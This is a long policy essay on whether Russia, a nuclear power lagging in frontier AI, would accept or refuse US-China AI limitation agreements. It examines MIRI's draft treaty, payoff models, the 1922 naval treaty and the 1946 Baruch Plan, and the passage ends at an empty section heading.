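# Russia, a nuclear power without frontier AI, and international AI agreements

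## Russia's nuclear privileges and the AI agreements that would leave it out

Russia is one of five states that are both permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The others are the United States, Britain, France and China. Russia ranks much lower in artificial intelligence. Most work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, happens in the United States and China. Russia trails both by a wide margin in specialised chips, money and skilled people.

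Some researchers fear that frontier AI could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction, and they have proposed international agreements to limit it. The United States and China are the natural founders of such an agreement. Russia, which has several thousand nuclear warheads and a veto in the UN Security Council, could then be subject to rules made by others. Its reaction would depend partly on the privileges it has now, which are narrower than many people assume.

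### What the law gives Russia

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX.3). The Soviet Union met this definition, and Russia took over its status in 1991. Because the cutoff date is fixed, a state cannot gain the status through later achievements or lose it through decline. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all acquired nuclear weapons without gaining the status.

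The treaty gives the two classes of states different duties. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, but lets them keep their own. Article II forbids all other states to receive or build nuclear weapons. Article III requires those states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require such inspections of the five nuclear-weapon states. In return, the other states received a right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) and a promise of good-faith negotiations towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI). Article VI has no deadline and binds "each of the Parties", so states without nuclear weapons, such as Ireland, formally have the same duty to negotiate as Russia.

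The Soviet Union also helped found the treaty. It was one of three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain, and the treaty could not enter into force until all three had ratified it.

Russia's other privilege is its veto in the Security Council under the UN Charter. Article 27(3) requires nine of the council's fifteen members to vote for any decision that is not procedural, "including the concurring votes of the five permanent members", according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. Russia can therefore defeat a resolution that the other fourteen members support by voting against it. The veto matters because the council is the only UN body that can impose sanctions binding on every member state or authorise the use of force.

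Both privileges are nearly impossible to remove. *Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter sets out two ways to amend it. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a general conference to review the Charter. Russia alone could not prevent the conference from meeting, but it could block any change the conference recommended, because that would also need ratification by all five permanent members. An amendment enlarging the council from eleven members to fifteen came into force in 1965, but only after Moscow and the other four permanent members had ratified it.

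Russia can also block amendments to the NPT. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. Russia's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty also has no expiry date, because the parties extended the treaty's original twenty-five-year term indefinitely in May 1995.

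Accounts of Russian diplomacy often mention a third device, the consensus rule, alongside the veto, but it is not special to Russia. Many international conferences adopt a decision only if no participating state objects, so a small state such as Malta can block a text just as Russia can. The conferences that review the NPT every five years seek agreement this way.

These powers let Russia block decisions in forums to which it belongs, but not treaties that other states conclude elsewhere. The United States and China could sign an agreement on frontier AI without a Security Council vote, an amendment to the NPT or a conference. Russia's legal powers would matter only if the two countries wanted something from the UN, such as binding sanctions on a state that refused to join, or chose to negotiate in a forum that works by consensus.

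### A holders' agreement and a general halt

"An AI agreement" can mean two different things for Russia. One is a holders' agreement, under which a few states (the AI holders) keep frontier AI and all the others forgo it. The NPT is the obvious model. If the founders chose the holders by present capability, Russia would be among the others, in roughly the position that Germany and Japan have in the nuclear order. It would give up the technology, open its facilities to inspectors and rely on the holders' promises. The holders would keep improving their models, so Russia would have agreed to fall further behind.

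The other is a general halt, under which every state, including the leaders, stops advancing frontier AI. This is a better bargain for a state that is losing the race. Russia would give up its chance of catching up, which may not be worth much, and in exchange the leaders would stop pulling away. However, a halt on new development would not necessarily take away what the leaders have already built. They would keep their lead, because they would go on using their existing models on far more chips than Russia has.

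A general halt to frontier AI development could still leave Russia with a lesser status than other states. Russia would not be barred from frontier AI while others kept it. But someone would have to set the limits, send inspectors and decide how to respond to violations, and Russia might have no vote in those decisions while other states did.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

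The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation whose leading figures believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary on each article. It proposes to stop the advance of general AI capabilities everywhere, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

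The draft's central limit is on the size of training runs, the computations that produce a model. Size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, would have exceeded them at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

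The draft also controls chips, because a limit on operations is of little use if nobody knows where the computers are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small owners can keep their machines at home without much risk to anyone. A data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches 10^24 in under three hours.

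The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take little more than 10^22 in four years, and the ban would lose most of its effect.

All of these limits apply equally to Russia, the United States and China, but the Executive Council that governs the agreement "initially consists of" only the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so each of them has a veto. The council sets policy, appoints the head of a technical body with a role like the IAEA's, and can veto that body's proposals.

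Several other rights belong to the United States and China by name. A monitored training run may start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved it in writing, and either country may refuse. If Russia joined as an ordinary party, a Moscow laboratory that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need an American official in its own data centre to sign off on the run. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the two governments, unfiltered. Americans and Chinese would also interview researchers who used to work on forbidden subjects, though the researcher's home state could attend.

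The MIRI draft's terms for an ordinary party are severe compared with the NPT's. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them, and the council may ignore other parties' recommendations. As an ordinary party, Russia would have less say over amendments than Ireland has under the NPT, where every party votes on amendments and is bound only by those it has ratified. Leaving is also harder. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons, while the draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The draft is more even-handed than the NPT on inspections, since the leading states must also open their data centres. But a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in the council, so as written a council member could block one aimed at itself.

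Scher and colleagues leave open the possibility of a Russian seat on the council. The council can grow, and they expect that states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may join it. They acknowledge in their notes that the permanent members of the Security Council will join the agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests, and they leave the composition of the agreement's council to bargaining. They also give a reason to keep it small, since every added member makes the agreement harder to change. The council may invite chosen parties to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. A full seat would be very valuable to Moscow because the consensus rule would give it a veto. The seat alone would not give Russia inspection rights, which the draft assigns to the United States and China rather than to council members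 in general.

The annotated treaty text mentions Russia only in connection with the history of arms control, but that history is a large part of the argument. To show that their mechanisms are feasible, Scher and colleagues rely on treaties that Moscow negotiated with Washington as an equal. Their precedent for a numerical limit is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They draw on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for monitoring factory gates, and on START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, for on-site inspections and the sharing of missile test data. The draft keeps those methods but gives China the role the Soviet Union had. That choice is understandable because China builds frontier AI and Russia does not, but Moscow might see it as a slight.

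Parties to the agreement would generally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to a state that stayed out. They would need authorisation to sell it even ordinary processors made with a 28-nanometre or later process, a category that includes much of modern electronics. Scher and colleagues expect the combined weight of the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states, attracting some with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure and pushing others with sanctions. If that failed, they believe the coalition could sufficiently suppress other states' AI projects. Russia already has poor access to advanced chips, so the threat of losing them may matter less to it than to other states.

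The draft's last resort is "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state, whether or not it has joined the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The Executive Council reviews the action, and other parties agree not to treat it as aggression. As precedents for force and sabotage, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

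The Security Council has a minor role. Appealing to it is one of the steps, along with sanctions and visa bans, that a party should normally try before using force, and the commentary mentions that the Executive Council might refer violations to it. But the draft doesn't require the Security Council's approval for the use of force. The stated legal basis is the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, extended to cover pre-emptive action against a technology. Many international lawyers would dispute that reading. A Russian veto would block UN sanctions and a UN mandate, but not the chip controls, national sanctions or the threat of force.

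### How far Washington and Beijing have gone

Scher and colleagues state that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The diplomacy of 2026 supports their assessment, although it has moved faster than one might have expected. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that it would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

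During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for communication about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit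 provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi described China and the United States as the two major countries in AI.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific point in a television interview. He said the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump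 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting also showed how far the United States and China are from limiting frontier AI itself. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In the same interview, Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

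No agreement restricting frontier AI exists. Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced caps training runs, requires chips to be counted, admits foreign inspectors to data centres or places a duty on Russia. MIRI's draft treaty comes with a hypothetical six-stage path from the present to a safe superintelligence. Joint declarations and confidential channels between the two governments belong to the first two stages, and the treaty itself comes only in the fourth. The 2026 talks do follow the draft's order, with the two governments negotiating first and other states hearing about it afterwards.

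If the United States and China ever went further and agreed to limit AI, they would face three questions about Russia. Would it accept a lesser AI status, perhaps in return for something, or would it refuse terms that rank it below China? Could it obstruct an agreement it had no power to veto, by staying outside or by helping others evade the limits? And would it side with China, its most important partner, even if China was writing the rules with the United States?

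## The view that Russia would accept a lesser AI status for a price

A state that is losing a race has reason to welcome anything that stops the leaders. On this view, Russia would accept a lesser AI status, whether that meant a ban on frontier AI or only the lack of a vote, because the agreement would protect it from something worse and a payment could make up for the loss of rank. The published work behind this argument deals with the United States and China, or with unnamed leaders and laggards, so the argument about Russia is a reconstruction.

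### Why a laggard gains when the leaders stop

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closest to making this argument. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to include the power to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. An American project would then threaten the survival of nuclear powers that could not keep pace, and they name China and Russia as examples. Such a state could try to steal the technology, attack the data centres or seek a deal for everyone to stop.

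They also assume that states put survival first, so each state picks the option with the lowest chance of disaster. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. It rates the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Russia, however, has little prospect of building superintelligence first, so continuing to race would do little to lower its risk, while stopping the others could lower it a lot.

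*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. In the model, a winner that has raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both states.

The paper's formulas can be used to estimate what a state far behind in the race has at stake. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of winning when both sides follow the same policy, the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −1. With the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty, the laggard's expected payoff is about −0.14 if both states race and +0.01 if both pause. Nearly all of the gain from pausing comes from avoiding a catastrophe that the other state would have caused.

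In the model, the same laggard would do slightly better, at about 0.03, if it raced while the leader paused than if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this pattern "Subversion". With these numbers, the laggard would keep to a mutual pause without outside incentives only if it thought a catastrophe was more than four times as bad as a safe win is good. But it would gain just 0.02 by racing, compared with the 0.15 it gains from a mutual pause, so a modest payment or penalty could be enough to stop it from racing.

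The model may not fit Russia well. It has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain. The laggard's gain from a pause also depends on its believing that superintelligence could escape control. A government that dismissed this danger would see much less benefit in a pause, although it might still fear for its nuclear deterrent.

### The choice as an inequality

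A simple inequality shows what Moscow would have to weigh. Russia accepts if

(p0 − p1)·d + b > v + s

The chance that a rival's AI undermines Russia's nuclear deterrent is p0 without the agreement and p1 with it. Russia's loss if this happens is d. The benefits the founders offer are b, the value to Russia of staying free to develop frontier AI is v, and the standing it would lose is s. The numbers below are illustrative, with d set at 100 to give the other terms a scale.

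If a general halt, the first case, cuts the danger to the deterrent from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the gain in security is 0.15 × 100 = 15. Some danger remains because the leaders keep their existing models and most of the chips. Russia has little chance of catching up, so v might be 4, and others run the agreement, so s might be 6. The total loss is then 10, which is less than the gain, so Russia accepts without any payment.

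Under a holders' agreement, the leaders keep improving their models, so p1 may be no lower than p0, which would make the gain in security zero. The loss of standing is larger, say 12, because Russia has formally accepted a ban that does not apply to the United States or China. With v still at 4, the founders must offer benefits worth more than 16, and Russia's decision depends on those benefits. If Russia also had to give up AI that could have protected its own forces, p1 might exceed p0, and each percentage point of difference would add 1 to the benefits required.

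| Illustrative case | Gain in security, (p0 − p1)·d | Cost, v + s | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halt | (0.20 − 0.05) × 100 = 15 | 4 + 6 = 10 | None |
| General halt, but Moscow thinks the danger is small | (0.08 − 0.02) × 100 = 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | More than 4 |
| General halt that will go ahead with or without Russia | 0 | 4 + 6 = 10 | More than 10 |
| Holders' agreement | (0.20 − 0.20) × 100 = 0 | 4 + 12 = 16 | More than 16 |
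| Holders' agreement with credible nuclear assurances | (0.20 − 0.10) × 100 = 10 | 4 + 12 = 16 | More than 6 |

The laggard's-gain argument is weaker if Washington and Beijing would agree to a general halt without Russia. Russia would then be safer whether or not it signed, so it could welcome the agreement and still have no reason to join unless someone rewarded it for joining or punished it for staying out. The security gain counts fully in Russia's decision only if the two countries would refuse to stop without it.

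Penalties can replace payments, since avoiding a loss of 10 is worth as much as receiving 10. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join their proposed halt once they understand the risks, and would hold economic sanctions in reserve if others refuse. But Russia is already under heavy sanctions, so more might not change its position much.

### What the founders could offer

A voting seat on the agreement's council would directly reduce Russia's loss of standing. The founders would pay nothing for it, but they would lose some control. Under the consensus rule in the MIRI draft, Russia could block the tighter training limits that better algorithms would make necessary. Britain, France and India might also ask for seats. The United States and China could offer Russia a vote on admitting members and using force but not on technical limits. Russia would value that less than a full veto, but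 it would still rank above every state without a seat.

Russia would value sanctions relief highly, but European governments already plan to use it to end the war in Ukraine. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe agrees on framework to ease sanctions on Russia* (2026) described a plan to lift sanctions in phases if Moscow signs and keeps a peace deal. The EU has three conditions for lifting them, according to RBC's *Die Welt узнала о трех условиях ЕС для снятия санкций с России* (2026): a ceasefire, a territorial settlement and the presence of Western troops in Ukraine. Governments that granted relief for an AI agreement could not offer it again for a peace settlement, so they would have less leverage over Russia in negotiations on Ukraine. The United States could not promise relief from European sanctions, and China is not party to the Western sanctions.

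Recent evidence suggests that economic offers have limited influence on Russia. In November 2026 the Trump administration shelved the idea of using business deals to persuade Russia to end the war in Ukraine, after Moscow showed little interest, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Moscow Times' *U.S. Shelves Plans for Business Deals With Russia to End Ukraine War* (2026). The proposals included American investment in Russian oil and titanium. Kommersant's summary of the same report, *Трамп отложил идею о бизнес-сделках США с Россией ради мира на Украине* (2026), says that Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had indicated that economic offers would not soften Vladimir Putin's position, and that the American side turned to territory and security. This suggests that the founders should not rely on money alone, though it might still work in an AI negotiation, since Putin may care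 far more about Ukraine than about the right to train large models.

The founders could also offer chips and access to the AI that the agreement permits. Under a general halt, this would mean existing models, which are already very useful to an economy. Selling chips would be politically difficult, because a country at war could use them for military work and the United States would have to loosen export controls that it now treats as a security measure. Renting Russia computing time in data centres abroad would be safer for the provider, but Moscow would know that the provider could cut off access within minutes.

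Technical help with keeping AI under control would be even cheaper to provide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so every state has an incentive to share ways to prevent this. As a precedent, the United States shared information during the Cold War on permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a state that has promised not to build frontier AI has less use for advice on building it safely.

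Assurances about nuclear forces are probably the most suitable compensation, because they address the danger that would lead Russia to want an agreement. Russia is mainly concerned about its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States could accept limits on missile defence, agree to equal ceilings on warheads, or promise not to use AI to hunt Russian submarines and mobile missile launchers. In the illustrative holders' agreement, credible assurances that halved the danger would cut the required compensation from 16 to 6. A treaty that treated Russia as a nuclear equal might also make its lower rank in AI easier to accept.

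The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recommended steps of this kind for reasons unrelated to AI, including accepting Russia's offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, and negotiating equal caps for the United States, Russia and China. New START expired in February 2026, so such limits are again open to negotiation. They would require large concessions from Washington, which has approved a nuclear modernisation programme of about $1.7 trillion and is planning a much larger missile defence system. Its rivals say that system would weaken their ability to retaliate. A promise about the use of AI would also be hard to verify. Unlike missile silos, which inspectors can count, a model that finds submarines may look like any other software for analysing sensor data.

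### Japan's bargain of 1922

Moscow's best-known response to an offer of this kind was to refuse the American Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946. The best precedent for accepting one is Japan's agreement to keep a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships, mainly battleships, for ten years and scrap those under construction. He also proposed a 5:5:3 ratio for the capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan. The resulting Washington Naval Treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

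Japan, a great power with a modern fleet, had agreed in writing to limit its naval strength to 60 per cent of that of its main rival, the United States. The historian Tadashi Nakatani writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that the limit was unwelcome to the Japanese navy, which had calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners insisted on 60 per cent because they had made much the same calculation.

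Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the ratio over his officers' protests. He thought good relations with the United States and sound public finances mattered more than an extra ten percentage points of battleship strength. He also understood that the treaty would reduce the threat to Japan by forcing the Americans to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without a treaty, the United States could have used its much larger economy to outbuild Japan by a wider margin than 5 to 3.

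Kato also demanded a security concession in return. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including American possessions such as Guam and the Philippines, though not Hawaii. The American fleet would therefore have had trouble fighting near Japan at the start of a war. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The United States gave up little, since Hughes believed that Congress would not have paid for major bases there in peacetime anyway. However, the conference also ended Japan's alliance with Britain.

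The bargain held for over a decade, then failed because Japan objected to its lower rank. Opponents in the Japanese navy began to challenge it openly at the London Naval Conference of 1930. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed after 31 December 1936, according to the notice reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). Ambassador Saito, who delivered the notice, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system". He said Japan would discard half its navy if all three powers accepted a common maximum, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a press report from the time in Papers Past.

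Parity had military value for Japan, even though that offer makes it look as if Japan cared only about equality on paper. The United States had to divide its fleet between two oceans and cross the Pacific to fight, so with equal fleets Japan would have been far stronger in its own waters. Security and standing both gave Japan a reason to seek parity in 1934, so the episode cannot show how much each mattered.

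Japan's case does show that s, the loss of standing, can grow after a state has signed. The ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, but the men who had defended it were losing control of Japanese policy. Rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo in February 1936, while he was finance minister. As prime minister, he had welcomed the treaty because it freed money for education and infrastructure. An agreement with Putin would face a similar problem, since a successor might regard his concession as a humiliation.

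The terms open to Russia could also be much worse than Japan's. Japan kept ten capital ships and the right to replace them as they aged, whereas Russia would have no share of frontier AI under a holders' agreement. Japan could also leave without surrendering anything, and Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters first. The 1922 precedent is therefore much better support for a Russian bargain under a general halt, with security concessions attached, than for one under a holders' agreement.

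### Whether the payments would last

Russia could keep its side of the bargain and still lose its reward. In 2018 the United States left a deal that had promised Iran sanctions relief in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and in 2019 it left the treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. The Quincy Institute reports the argument that these exits and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites eroded Russian and Chinese trust in American commitments. American sceptics make a similar argument about Russia's record. Sanctions relief is especially easy to withdraw, and the European plan described by The New Voice of Ukraine would let Brussels reimpose sanctions immediately after a violation.

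The less Russia trusts that promised benefits will last, the more it will demand. If Moscow thinks a benefit has only an even chance of lasting, it will count it at about half its value. In the illustrative holders' agreement, the founders would then have to promise more than 32 to deliver the equivalent of 16. Russia would also worry about losses it could not reverse, since engineers who leave the field or the country may not come back, and a laboratory closed for ten years would have to start almost from nothing.

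The objection is weaker under a general halt, because most of Russia's reward is the halt itself. If the leaders resumed development, Russia could too. It would have given up little by signing, and if inspectors caught the breach early, it would probably be about as far behind as when it signed.

For other inducements, the parties could proceed in small steps, with Russia receiving some relief after each verified step it takes. Having several guarantors would also help, since the Quincy Institute finds that inducements are more attractive when more than one power guarantees them. China could promise to keep supplying chips and computing time if the United States stopped, though Washington would have to accept that in advance.

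Some benefits are also slow to reverse. The Washington treaty required the powers to make surplus warships unfit for combat within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen, and battleships took a long time to rebuild. Dismantling missile interceptors would give Russia similar protection against a reversal, which a statement of peaceful intent would barely provide. A voting seat under a consensus rule may be the most durable concession, because Russia could veto any attempt to remove it, but that veto might also make the founders hesitate to grant the seat. If Russia took the seat and then broke the limits, Washington and Beijing might have to abandon the agreement and form a new one without Russia.

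## The view that Russia would refuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1946

The bargains considered so far assume that Moscow would ask for terms that the United States and China could meet, but it might not. Russia could reject a lesser AI status because accepting it would damage Russia's rank, because it did not trust the inspectors, or because holding out was the best way to get more. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946 and rejected a US offer to put atomic energy under international control.

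### Standing, secrets and leverage

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) argues that since the end of the Cold War, Russia has shaped its foreign policy around regaining the great-power status it lost when the Soviet Union broke up. The paper relies on social identity theory, a psychological theory that groups want to compare well with other groups. If the theory applies to states, Moscow values rank for its own sake as well as for the influence that comes with it.

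Larson and Shevchenko, in *Quest for Status*, describe three ways in which Russia and China have sought recognition: emulation, competition and creativity. Emulation means adopting the practices of the leading states, as Catherine the Great did when she tried to westernise Russia. Competition means trying to surpass those states in the fields they lead, and creativity means seeking esteem in a different field. A holders' agreement would rule out emulation and competition in frontier AI. A government that merely lags can dispute the rankings, announce a new programme or promise to catch up within ten years, but it can do none of this once it has agreed to forgo the technology. Accepting a lower rank in writing could therefore harm Moscow more than the lag itself, and the value of 12 for lost standing in the earlier illustration may be too low.

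Russia's decline may make it less willing to compromise. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) tries to explain why Russia has pursued status more aggressively than China. It links a state's willingness to take risks for status to whether its power is rising or falling. A rising state can wait for recognition, while a declining one may expect its claim to get weaker every year. Still, a refusal would not by itself prove that status was the motive, because a government that cared only about security would also resist many demotions.

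Distrust is a separate obstacle. Inspectors who checked a Russian data centre for forbidden training runs might learn what else its computers were doing, including work for defence institutes. Under the MIRI draft, everything they found would go to Washington, which has armed Ukraine, and to Beijing. In the illustrative general halt, Russia gained 15 in security and lost 10, so it accepted without payment. If it lost another 8 by exposing its secrets, it would want a payment of more than 3.

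Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. The agreements of the early 1970s avoided the problem by relying on satellites, seismographs and other tools that each side could use from outside the other's territory. This would be harder with AI, because satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines but not whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or forecasting the weather.

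Better technology might reduce the risk to secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that would let inspectors verify how the chips' owners had used them. It concludes that, with secure and privacy-preserving methods, most foreseeable difficulties would be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. But American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Moscow would have to believe that the mechanisms reported only what the treaty required. Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, but those treaties gave its own inspectors equal rights in the United States, which the MIRI draft does not.

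Refusal can also be a bargaining tactic. Suppose that wrecking a holders' agreement would leave Russia 3 units better off overall and the founders 20 units worse off. Any payment between 3 and 20 would leave both sides better off than obstruction, and Russia would hold out for a figure close to 20. The threat is believable because Russia gains so little from the agreement. It is much less believable under a general halt, because Russia would lose its own security gain by wrecking the halt.

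### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the US proposal to a report that a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed in March 1946. The group thought that inspections alone could not stop a state from making bombs, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

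Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, made the plan tougher and presented it on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. The treaty would fix the exact stages, but the general order was clear:

1. States would agree on a charter for the authority.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits, and bring them under its control.
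3. It would take over the dangerous plants, and license and inspect other atomic work.
4. Once the controls and punishments were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its remaining knowledge.

The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

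Baruch also wanted to suspend the Security Council veto in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate. Gromyko sent Baruch's text of 5 December to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). It kept the demand to suspend the veto and gave inspectors a right of unhindered access.

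Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had little strategic value here, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Baruch was therefore demanding that the Soviet Union give up a privilege it prized, even though the United States would have gained little from it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It reversed the American order by having states ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. Washington found the proposal unacceptable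 because only the United States had bombs to destroy.

The Soviet position on inspection softened during the autumn, at least on paper. In July, Gromyko had said that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to a press report, *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*. In October, one of the delegation's scientific advisers, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned his superiors that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and that Stalin approved the idea on 9 November.

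At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the majority could not put it into effect. Debate continued into 1948, but the plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American intelligence and military planners had expected.

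### Why Moscow refused

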